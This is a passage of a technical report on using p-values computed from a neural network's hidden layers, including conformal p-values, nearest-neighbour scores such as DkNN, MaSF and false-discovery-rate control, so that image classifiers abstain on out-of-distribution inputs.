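# Abstaining on out-of-distribution inputs with p-values from a neural network's hidden layers

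## The problem and the statistics it needs

A neural-network classifier learns from labelled examples to give each input, such as a photograph or a scanned character, one label from a fixed list. Its measured accuracy is a guide only to how well it will label new inputs from the same distribution as those examples, called in-distribution (ID) inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, and often no label on the list fits it. A classifier abstains when it returns no label. Since 2018, several research groups have published methods that use a statistical test to decide when to abstain. These methods record the activations that an input produces inside the network, compare them with the activations of ID inputs, and use the comparison to compute a p-value, which determines whether the classifier abstains.

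A common example of an out-of-distribution input is a letter given to a digit classifier. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network trained on it has ten outputs, one per digit, and no output for "none of these", so it classifies the letter B as a digit, perhaps an 8. A low score for the 8 would at least warn the user, but the score is often high.

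### Why softmax confidence is a weak signal

The usual score comes from the softmax function. The last layer of the network computes one number z per class, called a logit, and the softmax rescales the m logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

The classifier returns the label with the largest p_j, and that largest value is the softmax confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how far this confidence can be read as the probability that the label is right. Their digit network misclassified only 1.69% of the MNIST test images. Its mean softmax confidence was 86% on the digits it misclassified, 91% on random Gaussian noise, and 92% on notMNIST, a set of letters in computer typefaces.

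The exponential is part of the explanation. If nine of ten classes have a logit of 0 and the tenth has a logit of 3, the tenth's confidence is 69%. Raising its logit to 5 raises the confidence to 94%. Confidence also depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 20 from all ten leaves every p_j the same. The formula compares the digits with one another but doesn't measure whether any of them is a good fit.

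*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives the confidence of a ReLU network towards 100%. ReLU units output the larger of zero and their input, so a network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As the input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to the factor. The proof needs the mild condition that no two classes have identical coefficients in that region. The theorem does not directly cover images, because their pixel values are bounded, but when the researchers scaled up random noise, a median factor of 1.5 was enough to bring their digit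 network to 99.9% confidence.

Softmax confidence on real OOD images varies widely. For a digit network with convolutional layers, Hein and colleagues report a mean of 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on greyscale photographs. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, measured a mean of 33% on notMNIST, the same letters that produced 92% two years earlier. The two networks differ in architecture, and neither experiment isolates the cause of the gap. Softmax confidence on OOD inputs is hard to predict, though not always high, so the raw number is a poor basis for trust.

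The network's confidence is more useful for ranking inputs. ID inputs tend to score higher than OOD inputs even when both score high, so one can set a cut-off and abstain below it. Hein and colleagues set theirs so that 95% of digits passed. At that cut-off, 37.4% of handwritten letters, the OOD images most like digits, also passed, compared with 12.1% of clothing images and 0.3% of photographs. This simple rule remains the field's baseline. Five years after its introduction, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as "nontrivial to surpass", and a method that needs more computation has to improve on it to be worth using.

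### Layers, representations and neighbours

The softmax uses only the logits, the last few numbers that the network computes. A deep network is a chain of layers in which the first transforms the input and each later layer transforms the output of the one before it, up to the logits. The vector of activations that an input x produces at layer λ is the representation of x at that layer. *How to know when machine learning does not know* (Papernot and Frosst) describes each of these vectors as a snapshot of the network's analysis at that stage. Early layers respond to simple shapes and colours, and later ones to combinations of them. An early layer may have tens of thousands of activations, while the last layer of a digit classifier has ten. Some layers output a grid of numbers, which *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues,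 2020) flattens into one long vector.

Two inputs have representations of the same length at a given layer, so one can measure how far apart they are. The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is

d(a, b) = √[(a_1 − b_1)² + (a_2 − b_2)² + …]

which for the points (1, 2) and (4, 6) gives √(9 + 16) = 5. Now take a reference set of images with known labels and run them all through the network. The k nearest neighbours of a new input at a layer are the k reference images whose representations lie closest to its own. Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, use Euclidean distance for this search. Papernot and McDaniel use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

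A clearly written 7 should have close neighbours at every layer, most of them 7s. A letter B might have 8s around it at one layer and a mixture of 3s and 6s at the next, or it might lie far from everything. The neighbours' labels and their distances are separate evidence, and they can disagree. The search returns k neighbours however far away they are, so with k = 75, an input far from all the training data can still have 75 neighbours all labelled 8.

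Neither kind of evidence has a natural scale. A distance of 12 may be ordinary at one layer and extreme at another, so we need statistics to judge how extreme a value is compared with those of ID inputs.

### Testing a single input

Suppose someone has measured how far each of a very large number of fresh digits lies from its nearest neighbour at the last hidden layer. In this invented example, 5% of the digits lie at a distance of 11.5 or more, and 4% at a distance of 12 or more. A new image has a distance of 12.

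The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, here that the image comes from the distribution of digits. The test statistic is the number used as evidence, here the distance, and large values count against the null hypothesis. Before looking at the image, the user picks a significance level α, the highest probability they will tolerate of rejecting a true null hypothesis. With α = 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis if the distance is 11.5 or more. The new image's distance is greater than that, so the classifier abstains.

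The p-value carries the same information in a more portable form. It is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one:

p = P(T ≥ t, given that the null hypothesis is true)

where T is the statistic of a random digit and t that of the new image. Here p = 0.04. Rejecting whenever p ≤ α is the same rule as before, but the p-value no longer depends on the units of the distance, so p-values from different layers share a common scale.

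A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level α with probability at most α. The p-value in the example is valid because we assumed that the distribution of distances was known. In practice, we have to learn that distribution from a limited number of digits. One way to keep the p-value valid with limited data is to use a conformal p-value, which ranks the new input's score among the scores of held-out examples.

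Power is the probability that the test rejects when the null hypothesis is false. If 70% of typeface letters lie at a distance of 11.5 or more, the test has a power of 0.70 against typeface letters. Its power against clothing or photographs could be higher or lower, and computing power requires choosing a kind of OOD input first. Guarantees for these methods therefore usually concern ID inputs, since there is only one digit distribution to learn but OOD inputs can differ from it in endless ways.

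A valid p-value is easy to get and can still be useless for detecting OOD inputs. For example, a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, without using the image, is a valid p-value because it is at or below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time for digits. But the same is true for letters, so the test's power is only 0.05. A useful test needs a statistic that differs between ID and OOD inputs, which has to be checked empirically because a proof of validity doesn't establish it.

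The p-value of 0.04 means that about 4% of digits look at least this odd. It does not mean that this image has a 4% chance of being a digit (ID) or a 96% chance of being a letter (OOD). Those chances also depend on how common letters are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are letters, and the test has α = 0.05 and a power of 0.70. It rejects about 50 of the 990 digits and 7 of the letters, so only about 12% of the rejected images are OOD. If half of the 1,000 images are letters, the same test rejects about 25 digits and 350 letters, and about 93% of the rejected images are OOD. A large p-value means only that the statistic was unremarkable for a digit, and a low-power test often gives letters large p-values too.

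### The two errors and how to count them

Besides assigning wrong labels, a classifier that can abstain can make two kinds of error. A false rejection is an abstention on an in-distribution (ID) input, and a false acceptance is a label for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The standard terms "type I error" and "type II error" would be ambiguous here, because a type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis and the papers use different null hypotheses. The papers also differ on whether "positive" refers to ID or OOD inputs.

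| Work | Term | What it denotes |
|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | false positive | false rejection |
| Haroush and colleagues | type I error, false positive | false rejection |
| Hein and colleagues | false positive | false acceptance |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | type I error | false acceptance |

The last of these works makes abstention the default, so wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis means wrongly accepting an input. The meaning of "type I error" is not always consistent even within one paper. The abstract of *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) defines it as flagging an ID input as OOD, but the paper's list of contributions reverses the definition. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" avoid this problem.

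The pass rate is the share of a set of inputs on which the classifier does not abstain. On ID inputs it is also called coverage and equals 1 minus the false rejection rate, and on OOD inputs it is the false acceptance rate. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the inputs that pass. When Dziedzic and colleagues put a cut-off on the softmax confidence of a digit network, 95.6% of MNIST digits passed, with a selective accuracy of 99.8%, and 20.0% of notMNIST letters passed. These figures are useful only together, because a classifier can usually raise its selective accuracy by abstaining on every hard digit and can bring false acceptances to zero by abstaining on everything. A fair comparison therefore holds the ID pass rate equal, or nearly equal, across methods.

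Many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random ID input gets a better score than a random OOD input. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that ignores its input and 1 for a score that separates the two groups perfectly. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be well above 0.5 even when a network is confident on OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network had a mean confidence of 92% on letters, and its AUROC on them was 0.85.

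AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off, but it averages over cut-offs that nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of all digits. Raghuram and colleagues raise a related problem, that the full area tends to look optimistic when anomalies are rare, so they report only the part of the area where false rejections are few.

A more concrete alternative is the detection rate at 5% false rejections, which Haroush and colleagues call TPR95. It is the share of OOD inputs rejected when the cut-off is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Most benchmarks report its complement, FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that still pass. The 37.4% of handwritten letters above therefore corresponds to a detection rate of 62.6%. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) describes AUROC and FPR95 as the most common measures for OOD detection, and papers from 2026 still report both.

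The two statistics can give quite different impressions of the gap between detectors. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) for two older detectors, OpenMax and ODIN. Their average AUROCs over six OOD sets are close, at 0.89 and 0.86, but at the cut-off where 95% of ID images pass, OpenMax lets through 34% of the OOD images and ODIN 64%. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone who has to run a classifier at a fixed rate of false rejections.

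The rest of this report is mostly about four methods. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), by Papernot and McDaniel (2018), replaces softmax confidence with a measure of how much the labels of an input's neighbours agree across all layers, ranked against held-out examples. JTLA, by Raghuram and colleagues (2020) and called ReBeL in the p-DkNN paper, also uses the neighbours' labels, but it tests their counts separately at each layer and then combines the p-values. Max-Simes-Fisher (MaSF), by Haroush and colleagues (2021), doesn't search for neighbours. It summarises each channel of a convolutional network in one number, computes p-values for channels and layers, and calibrates the final combination. p-DkNN (2022) uses neighbours again but tests the distances to them instead of counting labels, and it abstains unless one class is significantly closer than the others.

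## Turning nearest neighbours into a conformal p-value

The distance example above assumed we knew what share of digits lie at or beyond any given distance. In practice, we only have a calibration set, which consists of ID examples kept out of training. A conformal p-value is based on how a new input ranks among these examples, and it is valid however small the set is.

The ranking needs a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the less an input resembles the reference data. With n calibration scores and a test score s, the conformal p-value is

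p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator stands for the test input itself. Suppose there are 19 calibration digits. A new image that scores above all of them gets p = 1/20 = 0.05, and one that scores below two of them and above the other 17 gets p = 3/20 = 0.15. No image can get a p-value below 0.05, so a test at α = 0.05 rejects only images that score above every calibration digit, and a test at α = 0.01 rejects nothing. Rejecting at 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration digits.

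### Why the rank is a valid p-value

The proof assumes only that, if the null hypothesis is true, the test score and the calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The rank of a score is the number of the n + 1 scores, itself included, that are at least as large. The p-value is the test score's rank divided by n + 1, so p ≤ α exactly when this rank is at most k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. At most k scores can have a rank of k or less, because all of them are counted in the rank of the lowest one, which is itself at most k. By exchangeability, the test score is as likely to be among them as any other score, so it is among them with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

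The argument assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the digit distribution. It does require the score to treat calibration and test inputs alike, which is easy to violate. If the calibration digits were also training digits, each would be its own nearest neighbour at distance 0. New digits would look strange by comparison, and the classifier would reject far too many of them. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) addresses a subtler version of this problem. Its method uses calibration examples during training to set how strange its artificial outliers should be, so the network is no longer independent of those examples. It therefore keeps a second calibration set, not used in training, for the final p-values.

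### Two scores from the same neighbours

A conformal p-value is valid for any score, even a useless one, but its power to detect OOD inputs depends on the score. The most direct choice is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) computes this distance at the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. The method divides each representation by its length, then takes the Euclidean distance r_k from the input's representation to the k-th closest training representation. The classifier abstains when r_k exceeds a cut-off, typically set so that 95% of ID data pass. The paper does not use p-values, but ranking r_k among the distances of held-out ID examples converts it to a p-value.

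The distance gives a rough estimate of density. If k of the N training representations lie within a distance r_k of the input, the density of training data there is about k/(NV), where V is the volume of a ball of radius r_k, so a large r_k means a low density. Sun and colleagues prove that a cut-off on r_k gives the same decisions as a cut-off on the estimated probability that the input is ID, if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID data are sparse. Real OOD inputs are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Letters, for example, probably cluster near the digits they resemble.

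The method depends on dividing each representation by its length. ID inputs tend to produce longer representations than OOD inputs, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Raw distances can therefore make ID inputs look more isolated than they are. On a network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1,000 photographs in each of 1,000 classes, normalisation cut the share of OOD images that passed at 95% coverage by 61 percentage points.

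The best k grows with the size of the reference set. Sun and colleagues use k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, but when they keep only 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best k falls to 10. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours performs about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

DkNN uses the neighbours' labels instead. Its score for an input with a candidate label is the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label differs from the candidate. Its search by cosine similarity turns out to be nearly the same as the Euclidean one. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ,

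‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so the closest vectors by Euclidean distance are also the closest by cosine. Given the same layer and the same reference set, exact searches for the two scores return the same k neighbours. One score then keeps the distance and discards the labels, and the other does the reverse. Their blind spots differ accordingly:

| Input to a digit classifier | Its neighbours | k-th-neighbour distance | DkNN's count |
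|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | Close, all 7s | Low | Low |
| A digit between a 4 and a 9 | Close, 4s and 9s | Low | High |
| A letter far out beyond the 8s | Far, all 8s | High | Low |
| A letter far from everything | Far, mixed | High | High |

The second row is an ID input, so abstaining on it counts as a false rejection, though it may avoid a wrong label. The third row is the more serious problem because DkNN's count there looks normal.

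### DkNN step by step

DkNN trains the network as usual and changes only how it predicts. After training, it stores the representation of every training input at every layer. A new input x goes through the network once, and at each layer DkNN finds the k training inputs with the most similar representations. To keep the search fast in large layers, it uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket, and searches only the matching buckets. This search can miss a true neighbour, which may weaken the score, but the p-value stays valid if DkNN uses the same hash tables for the calibration inputs.

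For each candidate label j, DkNN then computes the nonconformity

a(x, j) = total number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

It has already computed the same quantity for each calibration example, using that example's true label. The p-value of label j is the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as a(x, j):

p_j(x) = (number of calibration scores ≥ a(x, j)) / n

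This formula lacks the two 1s of the conformal p-value above. DkNN predicts the label with the largest p_j. The prediction's credibility is that largest value, and its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest value.

In an invented example with three layers and k = 5, an image has neighbours labelled 7, 7, 7, 1 and 9 at the first layer, four 7s and a 1 at the second, and five 7s at the third. The nonconformity is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 for the label 7, 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 for 1, 14 for 9, and 15 for every other digit. Suppose the 19 calibration scores are ten 0s, three 1s, two 2s, and one each of 3, 4, 6 and 13. Four of them are at least 3, so the label 7 has a p-value of 4/19, or 0.21. One is at least 13, so the label 1 has a p-value of 1/19, or 0.05. The remaining labels have p-values of 0. DkNN predicts a 7 with a credibility of 0.21 and a confidence of 0.95.

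Credibility measures how well the predicted label fits the input, so it is the number to use for abstaining. High confidence means that every other label fits badly, which can be true even when the predicted label fits badly too. Papernot and McDaniel found that confidence was high on most inputs while credibility varied, and they based their evaluation on credibility.

They tested DkNN on MNIST, on SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and on GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes), with k = 75 and calibration sets of 750 to 850 examples. Accuracy barely moved. The plain networks scored 99.2%, 90.6% and 93.4% on the three datasets, and DkNN scored 99.1%, 90.9% and 93.6%. For OOD inputs, they used images from other datasets and test images rotated by 45 degrees:

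| Network trained on | OOD inputs | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is lower than softmax confidence in every row, as hoped, but the comparison overstates DkNN's advantage. Credibility also tends to be lower on ID inputs, so part of the gap is a difference of scale. The mean also doesn't determine how many inputs pass. A mean credibility of 6% could come from letters that all have a credibility of 6%, in which case all of them pass at α = 0.05, or from 94% of letters at 0 and 6% at 1, in which case only 6% pass.

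Despite the large gap in means, DkNN did not produce fewer false acceptances than softmax confidence when Dziedzic and colleagues compared them at equal coverage. With both methods set to accept the same share of MNIST digits, DkNN accepted 23.5% of notMNIST letters and softmax confidence accepted 20.0%.

Papernot and McDaniel also used credibility to search the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images where DkNN's label had high credibility but contradicted the official one. Several of these images were plainly mislabelled, such as a 4 labelled as a 9.

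### Is credibility a valid p-value?

Dziedzic and colleagues motivate p-DkNN by calling DkNN's uncertainty estimate "not statistically well-founded" and promising "proper p-values" instead. They offer little argument for this criticism. The closest they come to a reason is remarking that earlier methods evaluate each class on the assumption that it is the correct one. Every p-value is computed under an assumption of this kind, so the remark doesn't identify an error.

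Suppose an ID input x has true label y. The pair (x, y) is exchangeable with the calibration pairs, because DkNN scores those with their true labels too, so p_y is valid once the two 1s are restored. Credibility is the largest p-value over all labels, so it is at least p_y. It can therefore be at or below α only when p_y is, which happens with probability at most α. This makes credibility a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the input is ID.

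The same argument links credibility to conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define this set as every label whose p-value exceeds α, and it includes the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Abstaining when credibility is at or below α is the same as abstaining when the set is empty. The guarantee requires the true label to be one of the candidate labels. Xie and colleagues show that if new classes appear in the ordinary stream of data, coverage can fall short by as much as the probability of meeting one. When a digit classifier is shown a letter, no candidate label is right, so the set should be empty.

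DkNN's own formula omits the 1s, and this does break validity, by a small amount. An ID input's p-value then falls at or below α with probability at most

(nα + 1) / (n + 1) = α + (1 − α) / (n + 1)

With 750 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the bound is 5.13% instead of 5%. The formula can also return a p-value of exactly 0, as it did for most labels in the example above, and 750 examples cannot justify that. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator fixes both problems.

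The case is stronger against reading credibility as the probability that the prediction is right. Papernot and McDaniel encourage this reading by plotting accuracy against credibility and treating a straight diagonal line as the ideal. A good classifier's p-values cannot follow that diagonal. Without ties, the p-value of the true label would be uniform between 0 and 1 on ID inputs, so about half of all digits would have a value below 0.5, even though the network labels 99% of them correctly. The charge is fair against this use of credibility, but the missing 1s are the only remaining objection to using it as a cut-off for abstaining.

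Credibility is also conservative, meaning that it rejects ID inputs less often than α allows. One reason is that it takes the maximum p-value over labels. This also makes OOD inputs harder to reject, since a high enough p-value for any of the ten digits lets an input pass. The other reason is that many calibration scores are tied, because DkNN's scores are whole numbers and clear digits often score exactly 0. The formula counts every calibration score equal to the test score as if it were larger, which raises p.

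One can remove the effect of ties by breaking them at random. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, analyse the rule

p = (A + U(E + 1)) / (n + 1)

where A is the number of calibration scores strictly above the test score, E is the number equal to it, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. This p-value is exactly uniform for ID inputs, even with ties. The price is that the same image can pass on one run and fail on the next. Deng and Fu also warn against a tempting refinement, in which the larger scores in a group get the smaller random numbers. It makes even a single p-value invalid.

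None of this fixes DkNN's main weakness, its low power. In the small example, a letter could be far from all the training data and still have 15 neighbours that are all 8s. Its nonconformity for the label 8 would then be 0, the same as for the clearest 8. Since every calibration score is at least 0, its credibility would be 1, the highest possible value. Breaking ties at random would put its p-value between 0.45 and 1, still far above any sensible α. Dziedzic and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data that DkNN accepts such distant points. Karzanov and Detyniecki point out more generally that control of false rejections often comes with low power, particularly when the score extracted from the network is weak.

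### The luck of the calibration set

The validity proof averages over the random draws of both the test input and the calibration set, but a deployed classifier uses the same calibration set for every input. If the calibration digits are unusually neat, the cut-off will be too low and the classifier will reject more than a fraction α of ID inputs. Testing more inputs doesn't average this error away, because they all share the same cut-off.

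For scores without ties, we can calculate the size of the error exactly. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the classifier abstains when an input scores above the 50th-largest calibration score. The false rejection rate is then the share of all ID inputs that lie above that score. If we replace each calibration score by the share of ID inputs that lie above it, the 999 scores become 999 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the false rejection rate is the 50th smallest of them. That quantity follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution. In general, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the result, the false rejection rate follows

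Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down

Beta(50, 950) has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a false rejection rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. This variation is tolerable for most purposes, and with calibration sets of similar size it matters more than the 1s missing from DkNN's formula.

The true rate varies much more when the calibration set is small. With 19 digits, its distribution is Beta(1, 19), which also has a mean of 5% but has a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. The probability that the true rate exceeds 10%, twice the nominal level, is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. A small α also increases the relative spread, which depends roughly on the product nα. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 calibration points, a test at α = 0.01 quite possibly has a true rate above 1.5%.

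Adjusting the p-values upwards gives a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false rejection rate is then at most α for every α at once. The adjustment replaces the i-th possible p-value, i/(n + 1), with an upper bound on the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, chosen so that all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The test loses some power because an input must be stranger before the classifier rejects it.

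### Controlling the share of wrong rejections

Even a perfectly calibrated test can produce mostly wrong rejections when OOD inputs are rare, as in the earlier example of letters among digits. In a batch of 10,000 inputs of which 1% are OOD, a test with α = 0.05 and a power of 80% makes about 575 rejections, and about 86% of them are wrong. If a person reviews every rejection, most of the inputs they see will be ordinary digits.

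The false discovery rate (FDR) measures this directly. It is the expected share of rejections that are wrong, where the share counts as 0 if there are no rejections. Holding the false rejection rate at 5% instead controls the share of ID inputs that the classifier rejects.

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, where α is the target FDR, and rejects the inputs with the k smallest p-values. A cut-off t on the p-values wrongly rejects at most about mt inputs on average. If it rejects k inputs in total, the estimated share of wrong rejections is mt/k, and the procedure picks the largest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below α. The cut-off is therefore stricter when few inputs look strange and looser when many do.

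The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If that set contains unusually high scores, every p-value rises. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR at α times the proportion of inputs that are ID. When many inputs are OOD, one can estimate that proportion from the number of large p-values and relax the target accordingly. They show that the procedure still controls the FDR with this adjustment, known as Storey's correction.

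Other procedures, such as Fisher's combination test, are less robust. Fisher's test checks whether a batch contains any OOD inputs by summing the logarithms of the p-values. With a large calibration set and three times as many test inputs, Bates and colleagues calculate that a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. The correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect accumulates over thousands of them.

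FDR control suits a batch, such as a day's scanned forms, because the cut-off depends on all the p-values. A classifier that has to answer each input as it arrives cannot use it in this form. FDR control also does not limit false acceptances, and when the evidence is weak, it may reject nothing and let every OOD input pass.

The size of the calibration set can force that outcome. Deng and Fu point out that, since no conformal p-value is below 1/(n + 1), the procedure must reject either no inputs or at least m/(α(n + 1)). In the example with 10,000 inputs, a target FDR of 10% and 999 calibration digits, the minimum is 100 rejections. Suppose that 80 of the 100 OOD inputs score above every calibration digit. On average, about 10 ID inputs will too. The total of 90 is below the minimum, so the procedure will usually reject nothing. With 9,999 calibration digits, the minimum falls to 10. Random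 tie-breaking also removes this minimum, and Deng and Fu prove that it preserves FDR control, even for scores with many ties such as DkNN's counts. But they find that it does not generally make up for a small calibration set.

The FDR is an average, so the share of wrong rejections in a particular batch can be well above the target. The guarantee also requires the user to fix the target in advance, so it no longer holds if someone sees too few rejections at 5% and switches to 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with an upper bound on the actual share of wrong rejections. The bound holds for every cut-off at once, with a probability such as 90%, so a user can compare cut-offs before choosing one.

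Song and colleagues base their bounds on the fact that, without ties, conformal p-values of ID inputs depend only on ranks. The joint distribution of these p-values is therefore the same for every network and dataset, given the numbers of calibration and test inputs. One can simulate this distribution from uniform random numbers and find a curve that the simulated p-values rarely cross. In experiments on synthetic data and a drug-screening dataset, their bounds held and were considerably tighter than earlier ones based on general inequalities.

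Other work tries to recover power by using information about when or where OOD inputs are likely to occur. For example, attacks on a computer network may cluster at certain hours, and defects in a scanned archive may come from one machine. Rejecting more readily in such cases makes sense, but dividing each p-value by a weight for its time or location destroys the exchangeability on which validity depends. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each test input with a held-out ID example, its mirror, and giving both the same weight. If the test input is ID, the two are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value.

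At a cut-off t, the method rejects a test input if its value is at most t and smaller than its mirror's. To estimate how many of the rejected inputs are ID, it counts the pairs in which the mirror has the smaller value and that value is at most t, then adds 1. Dividing this estimate by the number of rejections gives the estimated share of wrong rejections, and the method chooses a cut-off that keeps this share at or below the target. The weights may come from the test batch itself, provided that swapping the members of any pair would leave them unchanged. The method needs one ID mirror for every test input in addition to the ordinary calibration set, which means 10,000 extra digits for the batch in the example.

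## Which hypothesis the p-value tests

So far, the null hypothesis has been that the input is ID. Methods that otherwise look alike test different null hypotheses, and the choice determines what a small p-value means. There are three main options:

- **Any-class null:** the input comes from the distribution of some known class.
- **Predicted-class null:** the input comes from the distribution of the class that the network predicted.
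- **No-class null:** no class is close enough to the input to justify a label.

Haroush and colleagues formulate the any-class and predicted-class nulls for MaSF. A small p-value against either is a reason to abstain. p-DkNN starts from the no-class null, so a small p-value is a reason to answer, and the classifier abstains by default. What counts as a type I error therefore depends on the null:

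| Null hypothesis | A small p-value leads to | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-class | Abstaining | Abstaining on an ID input | Labelling an OOD input |
| Predicted-class | Abstaining | Abstaining on a correctly labelled ID input | Labelling an OOD input, or mislabelling an ID one |
| No-class | Answering | Labelling an input that no class is close enough to | Abstaining on an input that one class is close enough to |

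### Testing against every known class

MaSF condenses the network's activations into one score for each candidate class. To get the p-value for class c, it ranks the input's score among the scores of calibration images from class c only. With the usual 1s,

q_c = (1 + number of class-c calibration scores at least as large as the input's) / (n_c + 1)

where n_c is the number of calibration images in class c. *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (2024) credits this class-conditional p-value to a 2012 paper by Vladimir Vovk.

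The true class is unknown at test time, so the classifier should reject the any-class null only if the evidence counts against every class. Proposition 1 of Haroush and colleagues states that the following rule is a valid test at level α:

abstain if max(q_1, …, q_m) ≤ α

Suppose the letter B has a p-value of 0.03 for the class 8 and smaller ones for the other digits. At α = 0.05, the classifier abstains. It does not abstain on a handwritten 7 with a p-value of 0.30 for the class 7, even if the other nine p-values are below 0.05.

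The same proof shows that DkNN's credibility is valid. The maximum of the class p-values is never below the p-value of the true class, and that p-value is valid because an in-distribution input is exchangeable with the calibration images of its own class.

Haroush and colleagues' printed formula for the final p-value puts the extra 1 on the wrong side. The effect is as small as that of the 1s missing from DkNN's formula. With the 800 calibration images per class in their validity experiments, the misplaced 1 can raise the false rejection rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

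Ranking within a class gives a stronger guarantee than DkNN's ranking among all calibration images. Suppose a pooled test at α = 0.05 rejects 23% of 8s and 3% of every other digit. The average is 5% if all ten digits are equally common, but it rises to 13% in a batch where half the digits are 8s. A class-conditional test limits false rejections to 5% for each digit, so the limit holds for any mix of digits. However, it needs a larger calibration set. At α = 0.05, each class needs at least 19 calibration images before the test can reject any image for that class, and 850 traffic signs spread over the 43 classes of GTSRB average just under 20 per class.

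The ten p-values contain more information than their maximum. The method in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) returns the conformal prediction set, which is empty whenever Proposition 1 calls for abstaining. A set such as {4, 9} indicates that the input fits two classes.

A set with two labels can also result from a poor score. In one of Guan and Tibshirani's simulations, a single feature separates two classes well and nine others are noise. Sets based on the density of each class contain both labels for a large share of the points, because the noise features outweigh the useful one. Their method instead trains a classifier to tell each class apart from a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which gives more weight to the features that distinguish the classes. It therefore needs such a batch before it can produce a set.

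On ID data, the number of empty sets also gives information about the accuracy of the remaining predictions. An empty set always misses the true label, and on average at most a fraction α of the sets should miss it. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) points out that if α is 0.2 and 20% of the inputs have empty sets, most of the remaining predictions are probably correct. This inference doesn't hold when some of the empty sets belong to OOD inputs.

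### Testing only the predicted class

MaSF's benchmark results use the p-value of the predicted class alone. This p-value is never larger than the largest p-value over all classes, so at the same α the test rejects everything that the any-class test rejects, and usually more. For example, if the network classifies a letter as an 8 and the p-values are 0.03 for the class 8 and 0.08 for the class 3, only the predicted-class test rejects the letter at α = 0.05.

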